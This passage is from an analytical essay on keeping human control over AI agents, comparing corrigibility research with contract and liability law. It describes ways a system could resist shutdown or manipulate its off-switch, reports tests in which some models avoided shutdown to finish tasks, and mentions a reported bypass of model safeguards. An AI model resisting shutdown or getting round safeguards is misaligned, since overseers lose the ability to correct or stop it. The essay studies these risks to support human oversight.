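*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which restates the model in the standard form for games with missing information, describes the probabilities in the game as the robot's subjective belief. A robot whose 95 per cent confidence is mistaken therefore behaves exactly like one whose 95 per cent confidence is justified, even though people most need to stop the mistaken one.

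A system that is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal may still resist correction. Soares and colleagues describe a system whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The system is unsure what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it is certain that satisfaction is the goal, so it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

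Asking has no penalty in the game, but in practice it takes time. At 95 per cent confidence, deferring to a perfect manager is worth only 1 more than acting, so the agent would stop asking if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 1.

The game also supports a weaker kind of authority than a residual control right. The owner of a printing press can refuse a job for a bad reason or no reason, and the printer still has to leave the press alone. The robot defers only because it expects the person's decision to be useful, so her authority lasts only as long as the robot thinks she is good enough at using it.

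### Corrigibility and indifference to shutdown

Soares and colleagues wanted an AI system to accept correction more dependably. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system would at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, wouldn't deceive its programmers, would repair or report broken safety measures, and would preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed.

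They studied a simple case, a system with a shutdown button, and set five conditions:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the system for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The second reward is hard to choose. Suppose the system expects a reward of 10 from normal work and there is a 50 per cent chance of a press. It can mislead the programmers to lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but doing either would reduce its normal reward by 1.

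| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | **15.3** |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the system will resist shutdown. If it is too high, the system will seek shutdown, and if it couldn't reach the button it might do deliberate harm so that somebody would press it. Setting the reward equal to what the system expects from continuing its normal work removes both incentives, but only while that expectation stays the same. If the system suddenly expected 100 from its work instead of 10, it would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

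Stuart Armstrong's technique of "utility indifference" deals with this by adjusting the shutdown reward continually. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the adjustment is

(expected normal reward if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown reward if somebody does).

The system then expects the same total reward whether or not somebody presses the button. It shuts down when told to, and won't give up any of its normal reward just to change the chance of a press. But until somebody presses the button, it behaves as if it were certain that nobody will, and this has two bad consequences.

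An AI system may fail to make the other systems it builds respond to the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines respond to the button would take slightly more work. The system won't do that work, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown, because its reward is adjusted to make up for any shutdown reward it would lose.

Soares and colleagues call the second "managing the news". Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward without a press would be 10, and the adjustment would also give the system 10 after a press. Since it would get 10 either way, the system builds the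 arm.

A company would have the same trouble if, each time it cancelled one of a manager's projects, it paid her the average bonus on the projects it kept. She wouldn't fight a cancellation, but she would try to get all her bad projects cancelled. She would also have no reason to keep the cancellation procedure working.

Soares and colleagues thought another form of reasoning might solve the second problem, but they considered the first harder because compensating the system is central to the technique. Even defining "shut down" is difficult. A system halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it dropped the controls immediately, but it would have to keep running for days to take the building down safely.

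### Later theorems and designs

Soares and colleagues suspected that a solution might have to give up on a system that maximises a single utility function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports this suspicion with a theorem about environments in which a system can switch itself off for a reward of zero or tamper with its reward to get more than double the usual maximum for ever. The theorem shows that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across such environments if the system simply maximises its total reward. The paper proposes separate safety values that rank above performance.

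In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They accept the incentive that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid, but argue that such a system needn't manipulate people into pressing the button. If a system shut itself down as soon as it gained a dangerous ability, the shutdown would also warn people about that ability. That warning could be useful, but the owner couldn't tell from a shutdown whether the system had accepted human authority or simply achieved its own goal.

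In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes that recent theorems show shutdown to be a hard problem. One theorem, by Elliott Thornley, concerns an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably prevent the press. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down likewise gives an agent new evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will care whether it ignores the request.

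The point about information relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game and has the same weakness, which is that an agent that is sure the person is mistaken learns little from the request. The point about wishes is better, but it assumes that training has already made the agent care about those wishes. Thorstad acknowledges that people who expect badly misaligned systems will reject that assumption, and asks them to defend their own assumption.

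Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's theorem assumes that training leaves behaviour in new situations completely open. For every reward function that favours shutdown, an equally likely one favours some way of carrying on, so the chance that the system shuts down is at most a half and falls as the number of alternatives grows. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right for ordinary cases, but it is less reassuring about shutdown if a system has met few real shutdown requests in training.

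Another design, which Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tested in small grid games, trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent tries to do well in whatever time it has, but doesn't try to get more. Thorstad objects that this lowers performance. If a short run earns 1 coin and a long run earns 100, the agent picks each half the time and averages 50.5. The loss would matter less in a business where people decided how long the agent ran, because they could choose the long run themselves.

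### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to models with harmful values, too little knowledge, or too little wisdom to act well on good values. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to have good values and judgement of its own. But the constitution also asks Claude to be "broadly safe", which, as Lawfare reports, means "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms" for overseeing AI during the current phase of development. Claude may object, and may decline to help with something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to escape retraining or shutdown. Anthropic asks for this because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

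OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and added a separate principle on human oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the principle ranks highest, so no instruction in a conversation can cancel it. OpenAI's GPT models must stay corrigible and cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause, replace or shut them down. They mustn't hide relevant information or obstruct a correction, even indirectly, and the same applies to people's control over future models. A model that disagrees should say so through a legitimate channel if it has one.

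The new text also says that the model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident. This addresses the main weakness of the off-switch game, because the model's duty to defer no longer depends on its doubts. Suppose the office-supplies agent is 95 per cent confident that it is right and its manager errs 20 per cent of the time. If the agent's confidence is justified, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so a rule that makes it defer loses 1.1. But if the true chance that it is right is only 60 per cent, acting is worth −2 and deferring 3.2, so the rule gains 5.2. The rule is therefore worth having if the agent is overconfident in this way in more than about 17 per cent of cases, though an agent that could judge its own reliability perfectly wouldn't need it.

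In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives a further reason that has less to do with error. The company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one for its models to pursue by themselves. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

Both companies want a model to act even when its instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgement in such cases, together with faithfulness to human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sums up the result as a model that warns people when they are making a mistake but doesn't substitute its judgement for theirs. In the terms of the ownership model, the AI makes a provisional decision and people keep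 the residual control right.

The companies differ over how much a model should care about beyond its instructions. A commenter in an online discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, reports that some people think OpenAI's approach is safer. A model with long-term goals of its own could conclude that it should subvert oversight for the greater good, while a model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. That risk seems real, but a model without values of its own is only as safe as the people instructing it, and it has less to guide it in situations nobody foresaw.

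Both texts also contain qualifications that a model has to interpret. Anthropic protects "appropriate" mechanisms, and OpenAI protects the legitimate decisions of authorised people. Without some qualification, a thief who had copied the model could claim the same obedience as its owner. But a model that decides who counts as authorised has part of the final say. The risk is smaller for an order to stop than for other orders, because wrongly obeying a stranger's order to stop usually does less damage than wrongly ignoring the owner's.

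### Whether models comply with shutdown

In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading models sometimes avoided shutdown to finish a task. Clear instructions to allow shutdown usually, but not always, prevented this.

Researchers on one leading study concluded that resistance to shutdown may be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad thinks the evidence supports a much weaker conclusion. The models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from a single model, and in follow-up work, better explanations of how or why to shut down eliminated it. None of the models was doing anything seriously harmful at the time, so the results provide little evidence about whether a system would resist while causing a catastrophe.

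Thorstad is probably right that most of these models were trying to finish their work rather than preserve themselves, but the motive makes little difference to the person giving the order. Some models kept working when their instructions left a gap about whether the task or the shutdown came first. A manager who sees the office-supplies agent placing its fortieth wrong order may have no time to explain why it should stop.

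OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It also wants them to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, so that how they behave in tests better reflects how they behave in real use. Meanwhile, a deployer can, with almost no effort, add to the agent's instructions that an order to stop takes priority over any task.

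## Taking control back: step-in rights and termination for convenience

Even if an AI agent obeys every order to stop, people must decide when to give the order and who will do the work afterwards. Investors and governments have long made similar decisions about human managers and contractors. Venture capital contracts can give investors control of a company that performs badly. A step-in right lets one party temporarily take over another's operation when events specified in the contract occur. Termination for convenience lets a party end a contract without showing that the other side has failed.

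### When control should pass

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton asked who should control a company that an entrepreneur runs with an investor's money. The investor cares only about financial returns. The entrepreneur also gets private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the project or the chance to give jobs to friends. The contract between the entrepreneur and the investor can't cover every future decision, so it has to assign the right to make the rest.

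Hart's *Financial Contracting* illustrates the model with a decision to close or continue a project. The entrepreneur receives 10 per cent of the project's money and would lose a private benefit worth $100 if it closed. If closing would save $200, the entrepreneur and investor are better off in total if it closes, but an entrepreneur in control would gain only $20 from closing and so would continue. If closing would save $80, they are better off in total if it continues, but an investor in control would ignore the private benefit and close it.

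Bargaining could correct the first mistake, because the entrepreneur would accept $80 to close the project and the investor would pay up to $180. To prevent the second mistake, the entrepreneur would have to pay the investor at least $72, and may not have that much. So in this model, unlike in the basic property-rights theory, bargaining can fail to prevent bad decisions. This makes the model more useful for thinking about AI agents, which have no money to offer.

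Suppose the two cases are equally likely and nobody renegotiates. The table gives the joint gain compared with closing the project.

| Who decides | Closing saves $200 | Closing saves $80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur always | −$100 | $20 | −$40 |
| Investor always | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Investor only when closing saves $200 | $0 | $20 | $10 |

The last arrangement is the best, but a court may be unable to check how much closing would save. Aghion and Bolton therefore let control depend on events that a court can check, such as low earnings. The investor gets control in enough of these events to recover the investment, starting with those where closing destroys the least private benefit. An ordinary loan works roughly like this, since the borrower makes the decisions until a default gives the lender new powers.

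Low earnings are only a rough sign that a project should close. If the trigger identifies the right case with probability s, the average gain is

0.5 × 20s − 0.5 × 100(1 − s) = 60s − 50.

This is positive only if s is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. With a less reliable trigger, the investor should always have control.

Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that the first version of the model assumed the entrepreneur was more optimistic than the investor about risky projects, and had no private benefits. Other economists almost unanimously advised Bolton and Aghion to drop the assumption about optimism, but it suits AI agents better than the published assumption of private benefits. The office-supplies agent could carry on with a bad plan because it was overconfident about the plan, even if it didn't enjoy the work.

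### Evidence from venture capital

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, studied 213 venture capital investments in 119 young companies. They compared how much control investors had when a company did well with how much they had when it did badly.

| Share of investments in which investors have | Normal or good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
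| A majority of board seats | 25% | 36% |
| A majority of votes | 53% | 69% |

Some triggers were financial. One contract gave the investors voting control if earnings fell below an agreed figure, and another gave them three more board seats if the company's net worth fell too low. A third gave them a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months.

Control could also pass back. In 95 per cent of the investments, the investors' shares would automatically convert into ordinary shares and lose their special control rights if the company went public on good enough terms. The share price typically had to be three times what the investors had paid.

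These findings support Aghion and Bolton's idea that contracts can separate control from income and make control depend on events. However, voting control could switch in only 18 per cent of the investments. Kaplan and Stromberg studied the terms of the contracts, not how often investors used their powers.

Hart points out that the model doesn't strictly imply that investors should take over in bad times. A very successful company might outgrow its founder, in which case investors should take over in good times. He suggests that contracts avoid this because founders would have little reason to work for success if it led to their dismissal. Yerramilli (2011) later produced a model in which managers keep control only after good performance.

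An AI agent's effort probably doesn't depend on keeping control, so a deployer can take control back after success as well as failure.

Hart also considers investors who have control but must spend time or money to use it. If intervening costs 18, a manager can waste almost 18 before shareholders find it worthwhile to act. Creditors are tougher because they want their debt repaid now and gain little from the company's future profits. They may intervene even if this destroys a good business.

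A company that earns money from an AI agent is in much the same position as the shareholders, because stopping the agent also stops the income. The company might therefore give a second right to stop the agent to someone whose pay doesn't depend on that income, such as a safety officer. That person may stop the agent too often, for the same reason that creditors close good businesses.

### Step-in rights in public infrastructure

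Governments often contract with a private company to build and run a hospital, prison or road for decades, an arrangement called a public-private partnership. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) explains how a public authority can temporarily take over such a project without ending the contract. An authority might do this if, for example, the heating failed in a privately run hospital.

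Under the World Bank's sample clause, the authority can step in if it reasonably believes that it must act because of an emergency, a serious risk to people, property or the environment, or a legal duty to keep a service going. A cold hospital ward could meet all three conditions. The World Bank adds that the authority should expect to use the right only if it or a contractor it appoints is better placed to act than the company.

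If the company has broken the contract, the authority should normally notify it and allow the agreed time to fix the breach. In an emergency, the authority can take over first and give notice as soon as practicable. The authority should state in the notice what it intends to do, why, and when it will start.

The company doesn't have to perform the duties that the authority has taken over, but it often has to provide access and staff, and it mustn't obstruct the work. Its agreements with subcontractors need matching terms, because otherwise the heating engineers could refuse the authority's instructions. The authority has no duty to fix the problem, although some contracts require it to meet normal industry standards.

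Who pays depends on who was responsible for the failure. If the company had neglected the boilers, the authority can deduct its spending from what it pays the company. French contracts sometimes cap this deduction, for example at 15 per cent of the project's total price. If the company neither caused the failure nor accepted the risk of it, the authority bears its own costs and pays the company as if it had provided the full service, less any savings.

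Step-in usually lasts for hours or weeks. The authority can hand the hospital back whenever it likes, after giving the company enough notice to bring back its staff. If the company's breach continues, the authority picks up where it left off in the procedure that could lead to termination. The contract should also specify who is responsible for changes the authority makes, because the company may not want to answer for a new heating system it would never have chosen.

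### Why authorities often do not step in

A company that builds a hospital usually borrows most of the money, and its lenders want a chance to rescue the project before the authority ends the contract. The PFI Centre of Excellence's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024), a UK government guide to the privately financed projects known as PFI, describes what happens after an authority gives notice of termination because the company has failed:

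1. The lenders often have 90 days to decide whether to take over the company's position or transfer the contract to another company. The authority can't end the contract during this time unless they decline.
2. If the contract ends, the authority has a further period, perhaps 15 days, to decide whether to take over the company's contracts with its service providers.
3. If the authority doesn't do so, those contracts should end too. It must then sign new ones, with the same firms or others, or provide the services itself.

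Authorities often don't use their step-in rights. An authority that takes over a cleaning contract also takes over whatever the company owes the cleaners. The lenders' rights rank ahead of the authority's, and this order may prevent the authority from acting when it needs to. Some authorities consider paying the service providers directly, but may be unable to recover the money if the main contract later ends.

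Contracts can reduce this problem. In some Australian states, lenders agree that the authority's step-in rights take priority over their own right to enforce the debt. But priority is of little use to an authority that can't run the project. The World Bank says step-in rights may be unsuitable if the authority has no relevant operating expertise and can't find qualified contractors to help.

### Termination for convenience

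The US government can usually end a federal contract when doing so is in its own interest, even if the contractor has done everything right. This power originated in war, because the government didn't want to keep buying ships and weapons it no longer needed once the fighting ended. In 1875, in a dispute over naval machinery ordered during the Civil War, the Supreme Court accepted that the Navy could stop the work and reach a settlement with the manufacturer. The government cancelled contracts on a very large scale after both world wars, and later extended the power to ordinary peacetime purchases.

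Under the standard clause for fixed-price contracts, the government pays for completed work, the costs of unfinished work, a reasonable profit on what the contractor has done, and the cost of winding up. It doesn't pay the profit the contractor expected to earn on the remaining work. A contractor that would have lost money on the contract gets no profit.

Suppose a contractor expects to spend $80 million on a $100 million contract, a profit of 25 percent on its costs, and has spent $30 million when the government ends it. Leaving aside the cost of winding up, the contractor receives its $30 million plus 25 percent profit, or $7.5 million. It loses the other $12.5 million of expected profit.

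| | Paid on termination | Government finishes the project if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on completed work only | $37.5 million | $62.5 million |
| All expected profit | $50 million | $50 million |

Finishing the work would cost only another $50 million. If the finished project would be worth $56 million to the government, the two sides together would be better off finishing it, but the American rule gives the government a reason to stop.

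When a UK authority ends a PFI contract voluntarily, it generally has to leave the company as well off as if the contract had run its full course. This rule is closer to the second row of the table. The authority repays the lenders, compensates the investors and covers redundancy and subcontractors' costs. The PFI Centre of Excellence says voluntary termination is rarely good value for money, although it gives the authority more control and is less likely to lead to litigation than termination for the company's failure.

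The American rule encourages too much stopping if only the two parties' interests count. This bias toward stopping is easier to defend for an AI system that might harm other people, because the parties' calculation leaves out that harm.

American courts have also asked whether the government can end a contract for any reason. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy hired a company for work that included pest control, then gave the pest control to a cheaper provider. It had known about the lower price when it signed the contract. The Court of Claims rejected the Navy's defence that it could have terminated for convenience. A party that can end a contract whenever it likes, without paying anything, has hardly promised anything, so the court allowed termination for convenience only if circumstances had changed since the signing.

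The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit narrowed this limit in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had ended a demolition contract after discovering far more asbestos than expected and had invited new bids. The court upheld the termination and confined *Torncello* to cases where the government never intended to keep its promise. Courts also presume that officials act in good faith, so contractors seldom win on this ground.

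### What an override of an AI system needs

These contracts use triggers to protect the party in control from losing it without good reason. The entrepreneur would lose private benefits, and the hospital company might lose money. An AI agent has no comparable investment to protect, so its deployer can keep the right to stop it for any reason. The company that supplies the agent does have something to lose, but a termination-for-convenience clause could compensate it for completed work and the expense of winding up. The deployer then wouldn't have to prove that the agent had failed, which could take months if nobody understood why it acted as it did.

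Triggers are still useful as automatic alarms. For example, software could pause the office-supplies agent if it spent more than $5,000 in a day, even if nobody was watching. But a trigger shouldn't be the only ground for an override, because an agent can do harm without setting it off. In Darapaneni and colleagues' example, all forty bad orders stayed within the agent's spending limit.

Whoever takes over also needs the passwords, records and staff to run the operation. If another company hosts the agent, that company must agree to follow the deployer's instructions, just as a hospital authority needs subcontractors to cooperate. Otherwise the host could delay the deployer while it checks who is entitled to give orders.

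A standby arrangement costs money even when nobody uses it. In the earlier warehouse example, a standby that can take over in two days instead of 30 saves $1,680 each time the owner stops the system. If the owner does this about once a year, the standby is worth up to $4.60 a day. It is worth more if it also makes the owner willing to stop a faulty system they would otherwise leave running.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new system and has 12 minutes left on the current group of employees. Stopping immediately would leave some records in neither system and cost $600 to repair. Letting the agent finish the group is cheaper if it is doing less than $50 of harm a minute. At $10 a minute, finishing would cost $120. At $100 a minute, it would cost $1,200, so the company should stop the agent immediately.

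The deployer therefore needs two commands, one to stop immediately and one to stop at the next safe point. Developers can make the choice easier by dividing work into smaller steps. If each step took two minutes, the company could wait for the next safe point unless the harm exceeded $300 a minute. The person giving the order should choose the command, because an agent that decides when it is safe to stop could keep postponing the stop.

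People who depend on the system need to know what an interruption would cost them and who would pay. Under a termination-for-convenience clause, a contractor knows in advance what it can recover, so it can adjust its price. Customers of an AI service could plan similarly if the supplier told them how quickly it might withdraw a model, whether an older model would remain available, and whether they would get a refund.

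### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

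The reported trigger was a warning from another US company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had found a way past the safeguards that restricted the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

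The government's power came from export law, not a contract. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation aimed at military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had previously treated a model's weights or source code, rather than the model itself, as subject to control. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power.

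An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the statute. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The models returned in stages. On 26 June, the department allowed certain "trusted partners", including US organisations that run critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

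The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that requests blocked by the safeguards now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong".

As a way to stop the models, the order worked. Anthropic controlled the only authorised access and complied immediately. But the order had serious weaknesses by the standards of the older contracts:

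| | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported way past the safeguards, with no published explanation |
| Notice | None |
| Time to fix the problem | None before the withdrawal |
| Replacement | Anthropic's older models |
| Effect on users | All users lost access, although the order concerned foreign nationals |
| Handing back | A partial return after 14 days and a general return after 19 |

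The lack of notice is defensible because, if the government was right about the danger, a warning period would have given attackers time to use the models. The World Bank's clause also lets an authority act first in an emergency, but it requires an explanation soon afterwards. Just Security notes that, without a public explanation, some people wondered whether the order was connected with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. *Krygoski* leaves contractors little protection against a hidden motive, but in such cases a court can at least examine the decision and the government's reasons for it.

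The effect on users was much broader than the order required. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to determine users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept the models running for Americans, but it would have had to collect more personal information. Before any order arrives, developers who want to avoid total shutdowns need ways to withdraw a model from only some users or disable a single dangerous ability.

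Unlike contractors with a termination-for-convenience clause, customers had no advance promise of compensation. The interruption was probably easier to bear than a similar one would be later, because customers had had little time to reorganise their work around Anthropic's newest models and could still use its other ones. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a government could safely withdraw an AI system that hospitals or banks had relied on for years.

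Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement "a fragile truce". The department lifted the controls without establishing that it could regulate remote access to AI models, which left the wider legal question open.

### Where the precedents fail

Parties that rely on step-in rights or termination for convenience assume that somebody else can do the work. A hospital authority can hire another maintenance firm, and the Army Corps could invite new bids for the demolition. If nobody can take over, a party with a step-in right can only stop the work.

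For some AI systems, an off switch is enough. If a company's purchasing agent keeps signing up for subscriptions, the company can switch it off and go without new paper for a week while it finds out why. But when a system balances an electricity grid or assigns ambulances, stopping it may be more dangerous than leaving a moderate fault in place, so something else has to take over the work. People may be too slow or may have lost the skill, and a copy of the same model may have the same fault.

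The periods in these contracts are also far too long for AI agents. Lenders may have 90 days to decide whether to rescue a hospital project, while an AI agent can make thousands of decisions in an hour. A deployer could keep the same steps in the same order but pause the agent first, then use the following days to investigate, consult the supplier and decide who should run the operation.

Returning work to an AI agent also differs from returning it to a hospital company. The company has to pay for its mistakes, so it has a reason to improve before it resumes work, whereas an AI agent that goes back to work unchanged will probably repeat the fault. The deployer should therefore require evidence of a repair, as the government did when its researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards, and return the least dangerous tasks first.

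When no replacement exists, the deployer can follow the World Bank's advice to rely on other protections. The most useful protection for an AI system may be giving it less of the work. An ambulance service could let an AI system assign vehicles in half of its districts while human dispatchers handled the rest. If the system failed, the dispatchers could cover the whole area, though more slowly, until the system worked again.

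## Legal rules that protect the right to override

Stopping an AI agent usually costs somebody money, which gives that person a reason to ignore an order to stop. Legislators and judges can require consent before the agent continues, make somebody pay for the harm if it continues without consent, or forbid people from giving up the right to stop it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes these three kinds of protection for legal rights in general.

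### Three ways to protect a right

Calabresi and Melamed separate the question of who has a right from the question of how to protect it. If Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall, who is bigger, wants a cabbage, Marshall will take one unless the state intervenes. A state that sides with Taney can do so in three ways:

- Under a property rule, Marshall needs Taney's consent and must pay a price that Taney accepts.
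- Under a liability rule, Marshall may take the cabbage without consent if he pays a price set by a court or another public body.
- Under an inalienability rule, Taney can't sell the cabbage even if he wants to.

Different rules can protect the same thing in different circumstances. A neighbour who wants Taney's house has to buy it at a price Taney accepts, the government can take it for a public project if it pays compensation, and a sale that Taney agreed to while drunk may be invalid.

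A property rule can prevent exchanges that would benefit everybody. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land called Guidacres, divided among 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 people in the next town would pay an average of $100 each to turn it into a park. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million. But if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the total price rises above $10 million and the town gets no park. Some townspeople may also understate what the park is worth to them, hoping others will pay.

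A liability rule solves both problems, because the government can set the price of the land and raise the money through a tax. But an owner who is attached to his plot and really does value it at $12,000 gets only the official price.

### A sale that the client wants to stop

Suppose an investment firm's AI agent is selling a client's shares in a small company, and the client has the right to stop the sale at any time. Halfway through, she tells the agent to stop. The firm would earn $5,000 by finishing the sale. A court would put her financial loss from finishing it at $3,000, but her father founded the company, and she wouldn't agree to let the sale continue for less than $9,000 in compensation. The table shows the combined gain or loss for her and the firm, compared with stopping. It also shows the results for a client who cares only about the $3,000.

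| | Client wants at least $9,000 | Client wants at least $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Agent stops: $0 | Firm buys her consent: $2,000 |
| Liability rule | Firm continues and pays $3,000: −$4,000 | Firm continues and pays $3,000: $2,000 |
| Inalienability rule | Agent stops: $0 | Agent stops: $0 |

The property rule gives the best result in both columns, provided the client and the firm have time to bargain. The liability rule does badly in the first column because the court leaves out most of what the shares are worth to the client.

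DiCola argues in *Valuing Control* that people value control over property apart from any money it brings them. A musician may want to stop a politician he dislikes from playing his song at a rally, and payment may not satisfy him. Under a liability rule, he would be paid but could not refuse. This is a serious defect in a rule meant to protect the right to override, because that right is a right to make the decision.

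DiCola also considers a less common arrangement in which the firm would have the right to continue, but the client could stop it by paying an officially set price. If the price were $5,000, the first client would be $5,000 worse off than if she could stop the sale for nothing. Under the ordinary liability rule she would be $6,000 worse off, because she would lose something worth $9,000 to her and receive $3,000. She would therefore prefer to pay to stop the sale, though this arrangement is less useful to a client who doesn't have $5,000. Termination for convenience is similar, since the government decides and the contractor gets money.

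### When the threat of damages is too weak

A liability rule gives the firm a financial reason to obey only if it expects to pay more than it would gain by continuing. Let G be the gain from continuing, D the damages a court would award, W the money available to pay them, and s the chance that the client sues and wins. The firm has a financial reason to stop if

s × (the smaller of D and W) > G.

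Suppose continuing is worth $5,000 to the firm and does $20,000 of harm to the client.

| Situation | Expected payment | Financial reason to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Client is certain to win full damages | $20,000 | Yes |
| Client has a 20% chance of suing and winning | $4,000 | No |
| The company that runs the agent has only $2,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Court can put a price on only $3,000 of the harm | $3,000 | No |
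| The AI agent alone is liable and owns nothing | $0 | No |

The last row shows the simplest reason not to rely on legal claims against the AI itself. Giving AI systems property would make such claims more reliable only against a system that cared about losing that property.

A company can create a similar problem on purpose by running its agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Arbel and colleagues' A-corp carries the same risk because it has limited liability. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers would have a reason to charge more for agents that are hard to stop.

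Insurance can't solve the pricing problem. Nobody can make a leaked medical history secret again or compensate a dead person, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer has. Damages protect an override best when the harm is moderate, measurable and reversible, as it is with the office-supplies agent's unwanted subscription.

### Claims against the firm behind the agent

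A liability rule can still bind the people and companies behind an AI agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe several routes that US law might offer:

- Product liability applies to defects in design, manufacture or warnings. A victim can make a claim against any company in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness.
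- Vicarious liability makes a principal answer for what an agent does within the limits of its work.
- Negligent selection applies if the principal didn't take reasonable care in choosing the agent.
- Negligent supervision applies if the principal didn't take reasonable care in monitoring or controlling it.

If the agent finished the share sale after the client ordered it to stop, she could bring any of these claims. If other agents on the market had a working stop button and this one didn't, she could argue that its design was defective, because courts sometimes judge a design by comparing it with existing alternatives. If the button worked but nobody at the firm was watching for her order, a claim of negligent supervision would fit better.

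Calabresi and Melamed would generally put the cost of an accident on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Gabison and Xian point out that this rule may favour making the AI provider liable, because users often can't detect a defect and may be unable to change how an agent works. When an agent ignores a stop order, though, the cheapest remedy may be to cancel its passwords, which the deployer can do and the developer often can't.

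Vicarious liability could also discourage firms from keeping an override. A principal isn't vicariously liable for an independent contractor, and courts decide whether somebody is a contractor partly by how much control the principal exercised. A firm that keeps a close override over its agent could therefore become easier to sue than one that lets the agent act freely. Liability for negligent supervision reduces this problem, but only if courts treat giving up the override as careless.

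LawAI, a legal research institute, told Congress that existing liability law would work well for AI in some respects, but that in others it might penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation.

### Waiting for consent

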